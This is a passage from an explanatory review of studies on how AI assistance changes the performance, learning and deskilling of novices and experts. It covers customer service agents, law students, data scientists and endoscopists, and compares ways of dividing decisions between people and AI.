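The averages hide large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues divided them into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment:

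| Earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Change in customer rating | Change in share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | not significant | not significant |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

Luck may have exaggerated the differences in ratings, as it seems to have exaggerated the gains of weaker radiologists in the study by Yu and colleagues. Each agent had only about 33 ratings in those four weeks, so chance could easily shift an agent's average by 0.3 points. Agents with low ratings due to bad luck would tend to improve even without AI. A comparison with equally low-rated agents who had no AI should remove this effect. But the lowest-rated agents with AI improved by 0.80 points in total,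 from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of AI is 0.81 points. That is the entire improvement, so the estimate may include some recovery from bad luck. Similarly, some of the decline among the highest-rated agents may be lucky agents returning to their usual ratings.

Weaker agents probably did gain more, as in the study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, but by less than the table suggests. The harm to the top agents is less certain, though there is some other evidence for it. Their customers were slightly more likely to return within three days, and the agents seem to have changed how they worked.

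These agents handled several chats at once. Ni and colleagues estimate that if a top agent went from using AI in no chats to using it in all of them, the time they spent away from each customer would rise by 27%, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Their replies would be 9% slower, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. When top agents left a chat, half the time they went to the opening stage of another, where the assistant helps. The assistant may have led them to start on the next customer before they had finished with the last.

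Over-reliance on bad suggestions is a less likely explanation. The top agents used the assistant in 18% of their chats and the lowest-rated agents in 39%, and the suggestions both groups received were about equally accurate. If interruption is the cause, a firm could fix the problem by changing how agents switch between chats, without changing the AI's advice.

"Top" is also relative here, because the average agent had been in the job for four months. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people with ten years' experience.

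### People with more and less education

Workers at one company tend to be similar because they were hired for the same job. Cruces and colleagues recruited a more varied group of 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The 520 in the less educated group had finished high school and, at most, part of a further course. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school qualification.

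Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss whose business was in trouble. They read a short report with text, a chart and a table, then explained the cause of the problem and proposed a solution. About half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Content counted for two thirds of the score and writing for one third. Another AI model marked the answers, and its scores agreed closely with those of two people who marked a tenth of them by hand.

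The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set to zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Gain | 1.24 | 0.83 | |

AI closed three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The real effect may be larger, since about 13% of the people who weren't supposed to have AI seem to have used it anyway.

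The test's maximum score may explain a little of the narrowing. With AI, 21% of the more educated group and 13% of the less educated group scored at least 9.75 out of 10, and the test couldn't measure any further advantage these people had.

Unlike the participants in the Oxford medical trial, these people didn't have to supply the facts, because the assistant already had the report. People in both groups sent it about three messages each and asked for help with about 61% of the task. Around two thirds of users simply asked the assistant to write the reply.

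More educated people gave the AI more detailed instructions, while less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its answer in unchanged. These modest differences suggest why some of the gap between the two groups remained, but they don't prove that better instructions caused better scores.

Other experiments have found larger gains for weaker workers within a single profession. According to Cruces and colleagues, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of 444 college-educated professionals. It improved their writing by about 0.45 standard deviations, and people who had written worse without it gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested 758 management consultants on tasks that suited the AI. The weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%.

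### Gains for people who already do well

AI has widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers in some other settings. Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI business assistant. Cruces and colleagues report that average revenues and profits didn't change detectably, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost.

Running a business is much more open-ended than answering one email. The owner has to decide which problem to ask the AI about and which suggestion to spend money on. A weaker owner may ask about the wrong problem or follow generic advice that doesn't suit the business. This explanation is plausible, but the difference in profits doesn't establish it.

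The evidence on programmers is mixed. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) analysed data on more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among experienced developers. The experiments are better evidence of the effect of access to a tool, though the larger dataset may be closer to how developers use AI when they choose the tools and the work themselves.

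A trial at Texas A&M University suggests that skill in using AI can matter more than knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least nine hours over three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos and other people.

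The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. Students' "AI interaction competence" significantly predicted how much they gained from ChatGPT, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan use this term for the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them over several attempts. Beginners benefited more than advanced students if they had this skill, and much less if they didn't.

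The trial has several weaknesses. The paper first describes AI interaction competence as something students assessed for themselves, but later as something derived from their behaviour, so it isn't clear what the measure captures. The students were also studying language models, so those who are good at prompting may know useful things about the subject that the first exam missed. That knowledge would not help someone studying tax law. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, so the two groups that took the exam may no longer have been comparable. The outcome was also an exam taken after studying with AI, rather than work produced with it.

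A small intervention may help those who lack the skill. Among beginners with ChatGPT, those who received a list of topics and a suggested order scored 45%, compared with 38% for the others, and their scores varied less. The difference was only weakly significant, but the intervention is easy to try. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

### The cost of checking

Novices usually need more time than experts to check an AI's draft. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write a report and half an hour to check the AI's version properly, while a novice needs three hours to write it and two to check it. If both check the draft, the expert saves half an hour and the novice saves an hour. If neither checks it, the expert saves almost an hour and the novice almost three. So the people least able to see what's wrong with a draft have the most to gain, at least in the short run, from accepting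 it as it is.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to complete a data-science task with an AI agent that could write and run code by itself, and they thought aloud as they worked. The company had used the same task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI.

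The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions mentioned, so participants had to invent a reasonable stand-in. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label people who attend few meetings as likely leavers, then "predict" leaving from the number of meetings. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate without showing who will leave, because it only reproduces the definition of the stand-in.

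Fifteen participants built a working model. This error appeared in four of the six experts' models and seven of the nine novices' models, and none of those 11 people noticed it. Expertise therefore gave little protection, although the only two people who spotted or deliberately avoided the error were data scientists.

The researchers graded how complete each solution was and how valid, and tested how well people understood what they had made:

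| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Produced a fully working analysis | 2 | 6 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |

The experts more often broke the problem into steps, examined the data and questioned the agent's choices, but many ran out of time. One expert data scientist completed only an eighth of the work, though they understood everything about it. Two designers finished the work without being able to explain any of it.

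Across all participants, those who left more decisions to the agent completed more and understood less, and both associations were strong. There is weaker evidence for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People who explored the data before building anything had an average validity score of 65%, compared with 51% for those who pasted the instructions straight into the agent. But the difference in validity between people with high and low understanding was not statistically significant.

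The study included only 20 people, all from one company, who rated their own expertise, so it is better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they do. The time limit also made checking look less practical than it may be in a real job, where an expert could finish the next day.

Two participants asked the agent to check its own work and ended up with complete solutions, but neither caught the circular model. People who had been more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their results, but their results were no better than anyone else's.

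Experts can also fail to check the AI's work. Three of the eight scored zero on understanding. One handed the whole job to several agents at once and ran out of time before reading their output.

### Law students with two kinds of AI

A tool can make its claims easier to check by showing their sources. This matters a great deal in law, because language models sometimes invent cases, and a lawyer who cites one can harm the client and damage their own reputation. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared such a tool with a general model that reasons at length before it answers.

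The legal tool was Vincent AI, which searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds. The reasoning model was OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 127 students each did six tasks, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint. They did two with each tool and two with no AI, in random combinations. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the detailed results from the first version of the paper:

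| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Better quality, on four of the six tasks | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Less time, on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Total hallucinations | 3 | 11 |

Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations (invented cases or facts) as students with no AI. If all the students finished, they did about 254 pieces of work with each tool, and those using o1-preview produced about one hallucination for every 23 pieces. Errors that rare could lead a busy lawyer to stop checking for them.

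Both tools mainly made the work clearer, better organised and more professional. The reasoning model also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. The evidence on whether either tool improved accuracy was mixed. Polish helps, but it can also hide a weak argument, as it may have for some of the people who sued without a lawyer.

Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the students thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent AI for quality, but the measured gains, if anything, suggest the opposite. A firm that chooses software by asking staff which tool helped most could easily pick the wrong one.

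AI tools that search real sources can still make errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested research tools from the two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. Those tools are now old, but the result shows why a link to a source helps only someone who opens it and can tell whether it supports the claim.

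People may learn to check AI output after it misleads them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had come across none. But students who check more will also find more invented citations, so the survey can't show which came first.

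### Stronger and weaker law students

All the participants in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues were students, so it can't show what the tools would do for an experienced lawyer. Two earlier experiments compared stronger students with weaker ones. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 students four legal tasks, with or without GPT-4. The model raised quality only slightly and inconsistently, but it cut the time by 12% to 32%, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. On the tasks where it helped most, it improved the work of weaker students more, while fast and slow students saved about the same share of their time. AI can therefore narrow a gap in quality without narrowing a gap in speed. In the Argentine experiment, too, the less educated group saved no more time than the more educated group.

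*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an experiment with law school exams, found that GPT-4 helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Legal Cheek's *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* reports that, among the 48 students, the weakest improved by 45% and the strongest did 20% worse. With so few students, the exact figures are unreliable, and luck on the first exam may explain some of the strongest students' decline.

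In a more recent trial, too, stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview with Schwarcz. Possible reasons include tiredness, time pressure and too much deference to the AI. Precise writers also have more to lose when AI makes a sentence smoother but slightly changes its meaning.

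### Which tasks favour novices

Differences in how good the AI was at each task probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. If the AI's draft is better than anything the workers could write, everyone can improve by using it, and the weakest workers can improve most. The business email task was close to this. If the draft is better than a novice's work but worse than an expert's, the novice still gains, but an expert who defers to it does worse, which could explain the top law students' results. If the draft is worse than what either would write, only people who recognise that it is bad avoid harm.

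As models improve, a task can move from one of these situations to another, so AI may help experts more in a job one year and novices more the next. In a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers (2026), cited by Cruces and colleagues, inequality can also rise and fall as AI gets more capable. Most of the experiments here used systems from 2023 to 2025, which current ones have far surpassed, so they are better evidence of how gaps change than of who would gain from AI today.

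How easily errors show also matters. A customer who gets the wrong answer about a refund can complain within minutes, and even a new agent will then know that something is wrong. An invented legal case looks like a real one until someone searches for it. Ma and colleagues tested this difference by asking participants to review flawed work without using AI. One analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use a product, and 70% of participants noticed. Elsewhere, the text described a relationship that was practically zero according to the numbers next to it, and none of the participants noticed, including the data scientists.

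Finally, weaker workers often have more room to improve. The lowest-rated Alibaba agents started at 2.2 out of 5 and the highest-rated at 4.0, so only the lowest-rated could have gained two points. Percentages can exaggerate the difference, because a ten-point gain is 20% for someone who starts at 50 and 12.5% for someone who starts at 80. This doesn't fully explain the consultants' results, in which the weaker half gained 43% and the stronger half 17%. The weaker half also gained more points, unless the stronger half's starting scores were more than two and a half times as high.

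Having room to improve doesn't guarantee a gain from AI. In the Texas trial, students who knew almost nothing about language models had the most to learn, but they didn't clearly learn more with ChatGPT than with other resources, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask.

These conditions can also conflict. In the data-science task, the novices had a large skill gap and the agent could make up for most of it, but its worst error was very hard to notice. A manager who counted finished analyses would have seen six from the twelve novices and two from the eight experts, and might have concluded that the company no longer needed data scientists.

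## Whether assisted novices become experts

A company that replaced its data scientists with novices using AI would depend on people who may not be able to do an analysis without it. An assisted novice can stand in for an expert only while the AI is available and right. In the longer run, if AI does the junior work that today's experts learned from, the company may also have nobody to replace those experts when they retire.

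To find out whether people gain skill as well as better results, researchers let them work with AI, take it away and test them.

### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial of this kind at the management consultancy BCG, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Most of the consultants said they had no coding experience. One group received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time. The control group learned to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each person then spent up to 90 minutes on each of two tasks, drawn from coding, statistics and prediction. ChatGPT couldn't solve any of the tasks without human help at several steps.

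The firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI to set a benchmark. Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, but they did not match the data scientists overall. Those who already had some coding skill did as well as the data scientists on coding and statistics. A large gap remained on prediction.

Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the study found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The ChatGPT group was also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve because they had become overconfident in it, which is a serious weakness in people who rely on an AI for work they can't check.

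Three hours is very little time to learn data science, though, and the control group was practising too. The result suggests that people learned no more with ChatGPT than with ordinary resources, but they may still have learned something. The paper's sample size is also unclear. Its abstract gives 573 consultants, while the text describes a trial of 986, of whom 487 submitted work. If struggling participants gave up more often in one group than in the other, the comparison would be biased.

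### Time spent on the task

The Argentine business-email experiment by Cruces and colleagues ended with a similar test. Participants lost access to the assistant as soon as they sent their reply. They then had to explain the root cause of the problem to their boss, who supposedly hadn't read the email yet, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report.

Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The difference for more educated people was 0.07 and not statistically significant. These gains are much smaller than the gains in the emails, and they came entirely from the question about the root cause. Less educated people who had used AI still scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated people who had used it.

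Cruces and colleagues then grouped the people who had AI by how much of the task they asked it to help with and how long they spent on the task. Scores are in standard deviations above the group that was below the median on both measures.

| Heavy users of the AI | Email | Test without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spent more time on the task | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Spent less time on the task | 1.97 | 0.07 |

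A manager who saw only the emails couldn't have told these two groups apart. But people who spent more time and used the AI lightly also did well on the test, so the extra time may have helped regardless of how much they used the AI. People also chose how long to spend, and conscientious people might remember more anyway. The pattern held after adjusting for education, age, gender and work experience, but none of these measures conscientiousness. The test came immediately afterward and covered the same problem, so it can't show whether anyone would handle the next problem better.

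A trial with programmers found that AI can reduce learning. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes the trial, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, code reading and debugging. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept up their learning, while those who simply delegated did not.

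### Law students who did better afterwards

Four professors at the University of Minnesota expected to find the same kind of harm in law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz report a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. The subject was servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind later owners of an object. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* (2026) sets out the four stages:

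| Task | Time limit | AI allowed |
|---|---:|---|
| Summarise the law from five sources | 75 minutes | One group only |
| Answer six closed-book questions | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Apply the law to a client's case | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the memo on the client's case | 20 minutes | Everybody |

Students with AI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. After losing the AI, they did no worse on the closed-book questions and wrote better memos on the client's case, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse.

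In the American Arbitration Association interview, Schwarcz argues that the AI helped students understand the rules, and that this understanding carried over. The evidence is that the advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of each student's summary. But students could consult these summaries while writing about the client's case, so those who had used AI had better notes. That would produce the same statistical pattern even if they understood the law no better. The abstract reports an advantage only for the task with notes, which fits this explanation, although six questions could easily be too few to detect a modest difference in understanding.

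A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) also objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the material. The researchers replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that they had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the control group used 69 minutes on average. The first two points are reasonable, but the 69-minute average could support either side, since people who are short of time also use nearly all of it.

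How the students used the AI probably also mattered. The researchers told them to have it draft a summary, then read the sources themselves, check the draft and ask about anything unclear. Students who pasted in the sources and submitted the first answer might have learned much less. Schwarcz says that a different design might have produced the harm the researchers expected, and that there are still no data on how years of AI use affect a lawyer's skills.

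In this trial, as mentioned earlier, stronger students' memos tended to get slightly worse when revised with AI, while weaker ones improved. But everyone used AI to revise, so the trial can't separate damage done by the AI from luck in how the first drafts were marked.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Experts can also lose skills they already have, which researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help detect polyps (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

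Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive without it.

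The main objection is that other things changed at the same time, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases, and the study had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

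The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% doctors had achieved before they had AI. In randomised trials, AI raises the rate by about 8 points, so if the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. A change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful.

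The decline was steepest at the centres that started with the highest rates. Luck in the first period could explain that pattern, but not why the average fell. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters most for preventing cancer, stayed at about 0.06.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since looked for it in a larger trial in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

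| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The difference almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors neither gained from the AI nor clearly lost skill. Their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different growths.

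Both studies could still be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors pay less attention when they expect the AI to return, their performance could fall without any lasting loss of skill. A hospital should worry about both inattention and lost skill, but inattention may be much easier to reverse.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring about learning. The less experienced doctors did their last set of examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, so one might have expected them to improve with practice. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

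Two other studies are more encouraging. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up over three years, and that doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors in Poland who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. That study had only six doctors, who may have differed in many other ways.

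### How a short-term gain can become a long-run loss

None of these studies lasted long enough to follow a profession as one generation replaces another. The model by Aouad and colleagues shows how AI could raise everyone's output at first and lower it later. A worker's total input to a task is

*x* = *e* + *h*(*s*, *a*)

Here *e* is effort, *s* is skill and *a* is the level of AI assistance. The function *h* increases with both *s* and *a*. Output rises with *x*, but with diminishing returns, while each unit of effort is equally burdensome. Workers add effort until the extra output no longer justifies the burden, so those with more skill or better AI put in less effort.

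In the model, workers' effort raises their skill as well as their output. Workers move up or down between skill levels, and those who put in more effort move up faster. If skill never changed, better AI would not reduce output, because workers would cut their effort by no more than the AI contributed.

In a hypothetical example, *h* is *s* + *a*, and output is 100 × (1 − 0.4^(*x*/6)). Novices have a skill of 2 and experts a skill of 10, and effort is worthwhile only until *x* reaches 6. Novices without AI therefore put in 4 units of effort, while experts, already past 6, put in none. Each year, 20% of novices become experts, and 10% of experts retire and are replaced by novices. In the long run, two thirds of the workforce are experts.

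Then an AI is introduced that adds 5. Novices can now reach 7 without effort, so they stop trying, and only 2% a year become experts. The share of experts eventually falls to one sixth.

| | Novice's output | Expert's output | Share of experts | Average output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 60 | 78 | 2/3 | 72 |
| Just after AI arrives | 66 | 90 | 2/3 | 82 |
| Long run with AI | 66 | 90 | 1/6 | 70 |

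Novices and experts both produce more with AI, yet average output ends up lower because so few experts are left. An experiment run in the first year would show a gain of 10 points. If the AI failed in the long run, average output would drop to 63, below the original 72, even if novices returned to their old level of effort.

The result depends on how good the AI is. If it added 7 instead of 5, novices would produce 75 each, and a workforce with no experts would outperform the original one for as long as the AI kept working. The model assumes the AI doesn't improve, so it leaves out the possibility that AI improves faster than people's skills decline.

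It also assumes that workers choose their effort without considering what they will learn from it, although Aouad and colleagues find that most of their results hold for workers who think ahead. The assumption that AI affects learning only through effort is more questionable. An AI that explains its work could teach a novice more per hour, and then the share of experts might not fall. The programmers who asked conceptual questions are some evidence for this, and the law students would be too if their advantage came from understanding rather than from better notes.

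Aouad and colleagues also consider an AI that sometimes fails. If its good answers get better but it fails just as often, workers may cut their effort so much that the extra losses when it fails outweigh the gains when it works. Skilled workers may respond differently if they are better at judging the AI's output, because their effort is then more likely to help. They keep working and improving, while novices put in little effort and don't improve. Over time, the workforce can split into a highly skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between.

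## Choosing who gets AI assistance and in what form

A hospital or bank doesn't have to choose between giving every employee an AI adviser and giving it to nobody. For each type of case, it can let a person decide alone, let the AI decide alone, or let the person decide after seeing the AI's advice. A fourth option is independent aggregation, in which the person and the AI judge separately and a fixed rule combines their answers. Each option calls for different measurements:

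| Option | What to measure first |
|---|---|
| Person alone | The person's score without the AI |
| AI alone | The AI's score on the same cases |
| Person advised by AI | Both scores, and how often people follow right advice and wrong advice |
| Independent aggregation | Both scores, and how often each is right when the other is wrong |

The standalone scores are enough to choose between the person and the AI. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), the randomised car-loan experiment mentioned earlier, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so a lender dividing the work between them would have done better to give the machine the hard loans than the easy ones.

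Standalone scores reveal much less about how a person and an AI will perform together because they don't show how many mistakes the two share. Microsoft's diagnostic system is one example. The theorem by Peng and colleagues, which also covers three or more parties, shows why an organisation can't rely on a standard rule without measuring this overlap.

How people use advice is equally hard to guess. In a randomised field experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) found that arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected the experts' decisions. Ignoring arbitrary differences is sensible, but if these experts also ignore meaningful ones, a better algorithm will do little to change their decisions.

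### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* tests a simple form of independent aggregation called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person votes only when the first person and the AI give different answers.

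The researchers simulated the tree using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without advice, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

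In five of the datasets, each person had judged the same cases with and without advice, so the researchers could divide participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The table shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with giving the first person AI advice.

| First person | Any tiebreaker | Low-performing tiebreaker | Middle-performing tiebreaker | High-performing tiebreaker |
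|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low performer | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Low performers gained the most, but the tiebreaker's skill mattered at every level. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and senior doctors settle only the disagreements.

The tree did better than advice because people rarely changed their minds. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in most of these. The published averages imply roughly the following results for every 100 cases:

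| How the disagreement is settled | Right when only the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when only the first person was right (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First person decides after seeing the advice | 7 | 10 | 17 or 18 |
| Tiebreaker decides | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| AI's answer always wins | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the AI's advice were good at resisting it when it was wrong, but they also resisted it when it was right. The tiebreakers had no first answer to defend, but they often made the same mistakes as the AI, probably because some cases are hard for everyone.

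As the last row shows, the tree did no better on average than simply accepting the AI's answers would have. The tree can beat the AI when people are about as accurate as the AI and make different mistakes. If two people and an AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree is right 90% of the time. If the AI is right 87% of the time and the people only 51%, the tree is right about 70% of the time. The second example resembles the dataset of fake hotel reviews, where advice with explanations beat the tree in three of seven conditions. In the nine other conditions with explanations, the tree did better or about equally well.

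The tree needs a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average, 100 cases take about 133 human judgments instead of 100. The comparison with advice isn't quite fair, because an organisation could spend the same extra time on a second opinion for people who have AI advice. The simulation also can't show how tiebreakers would behave if they knew they received only disputed cases. With the tree, people keep practising without AI, which might protect their skills, but nobody has tested this over years of use.

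### Which predictions to show and which cases to automate

Another approach is to let the AI settle some cases and leave the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to choose these cases without trying out every possible arrangement. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.)

Suppose an AI estimates the probability *x* that a statement is true, and its estimates are calibrated. If it decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers then measure *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the estimate *x*. The rule for each value of *x* is

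automate if the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* exceeds *V*(*x*); otherwise leave the case to a person

They call *V* a "sufficient statistic" because, under their assumptions, a designer doesn't need to know anything else about how people use the AI, such as whether they do badly because they distrust it, overrate themselves or stop trying.

To estimate *V*, the researchers asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimates and could search the web. They did worse than if they had followed the estimate when it was below 33% or above 69%, but better than the AI when it was in between. When the estimate was 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time.

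Whether to give people exact estimates or blurred ones also depends on the shape of *V*. Participants were right about 73% of the time at an estimate of 24%, 64% at 57% and 79% at 81%. Someone who knows only that 65% of the statements are true has a predicted accuracy of 67%. Sorting the statements into three groups and showing each group's average estimate raises predicted accuracy to 73%. Because *V* is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends, more exact information never makes people less accurate on average. If *V* had a hump in the middle, perhaps because people stopped checking when they saw a confident estimate, hiding some of the estimates could have been better.

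The researchers then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| People decide everything without AI estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with exact estimates | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with estimates | 74.9% |

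The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Each result was within 1.6 points of the prediction from the first experiment. This was a demanding test of the predictions because participants in the first experiment had seen only exact estimates.

Dividing the cases between the AI and people therefore produced nearly all of the gain over the AI alone. Once the AI had handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its estimates on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. But if a person must make every decision, showing them the AI's estimates is worthwhile.

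The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues point out that this can fail when the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose an expert has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI shows 50% because the evidence favors neither answer, the expert can only guess. If it shows 50% because a designer has averaged cases the AI rates as almost certainly true with cases it rates as almost certainly false, the expert can tell them apart. The expert is therefore much more accurate in the second situation, though the number shown is the same. In the fact-checking experiment, human and AI judgments were only weakly correlated, so the assumption did little harm. A hospital should be more careful about using the method with specialists, and should test the chosen policy directly.

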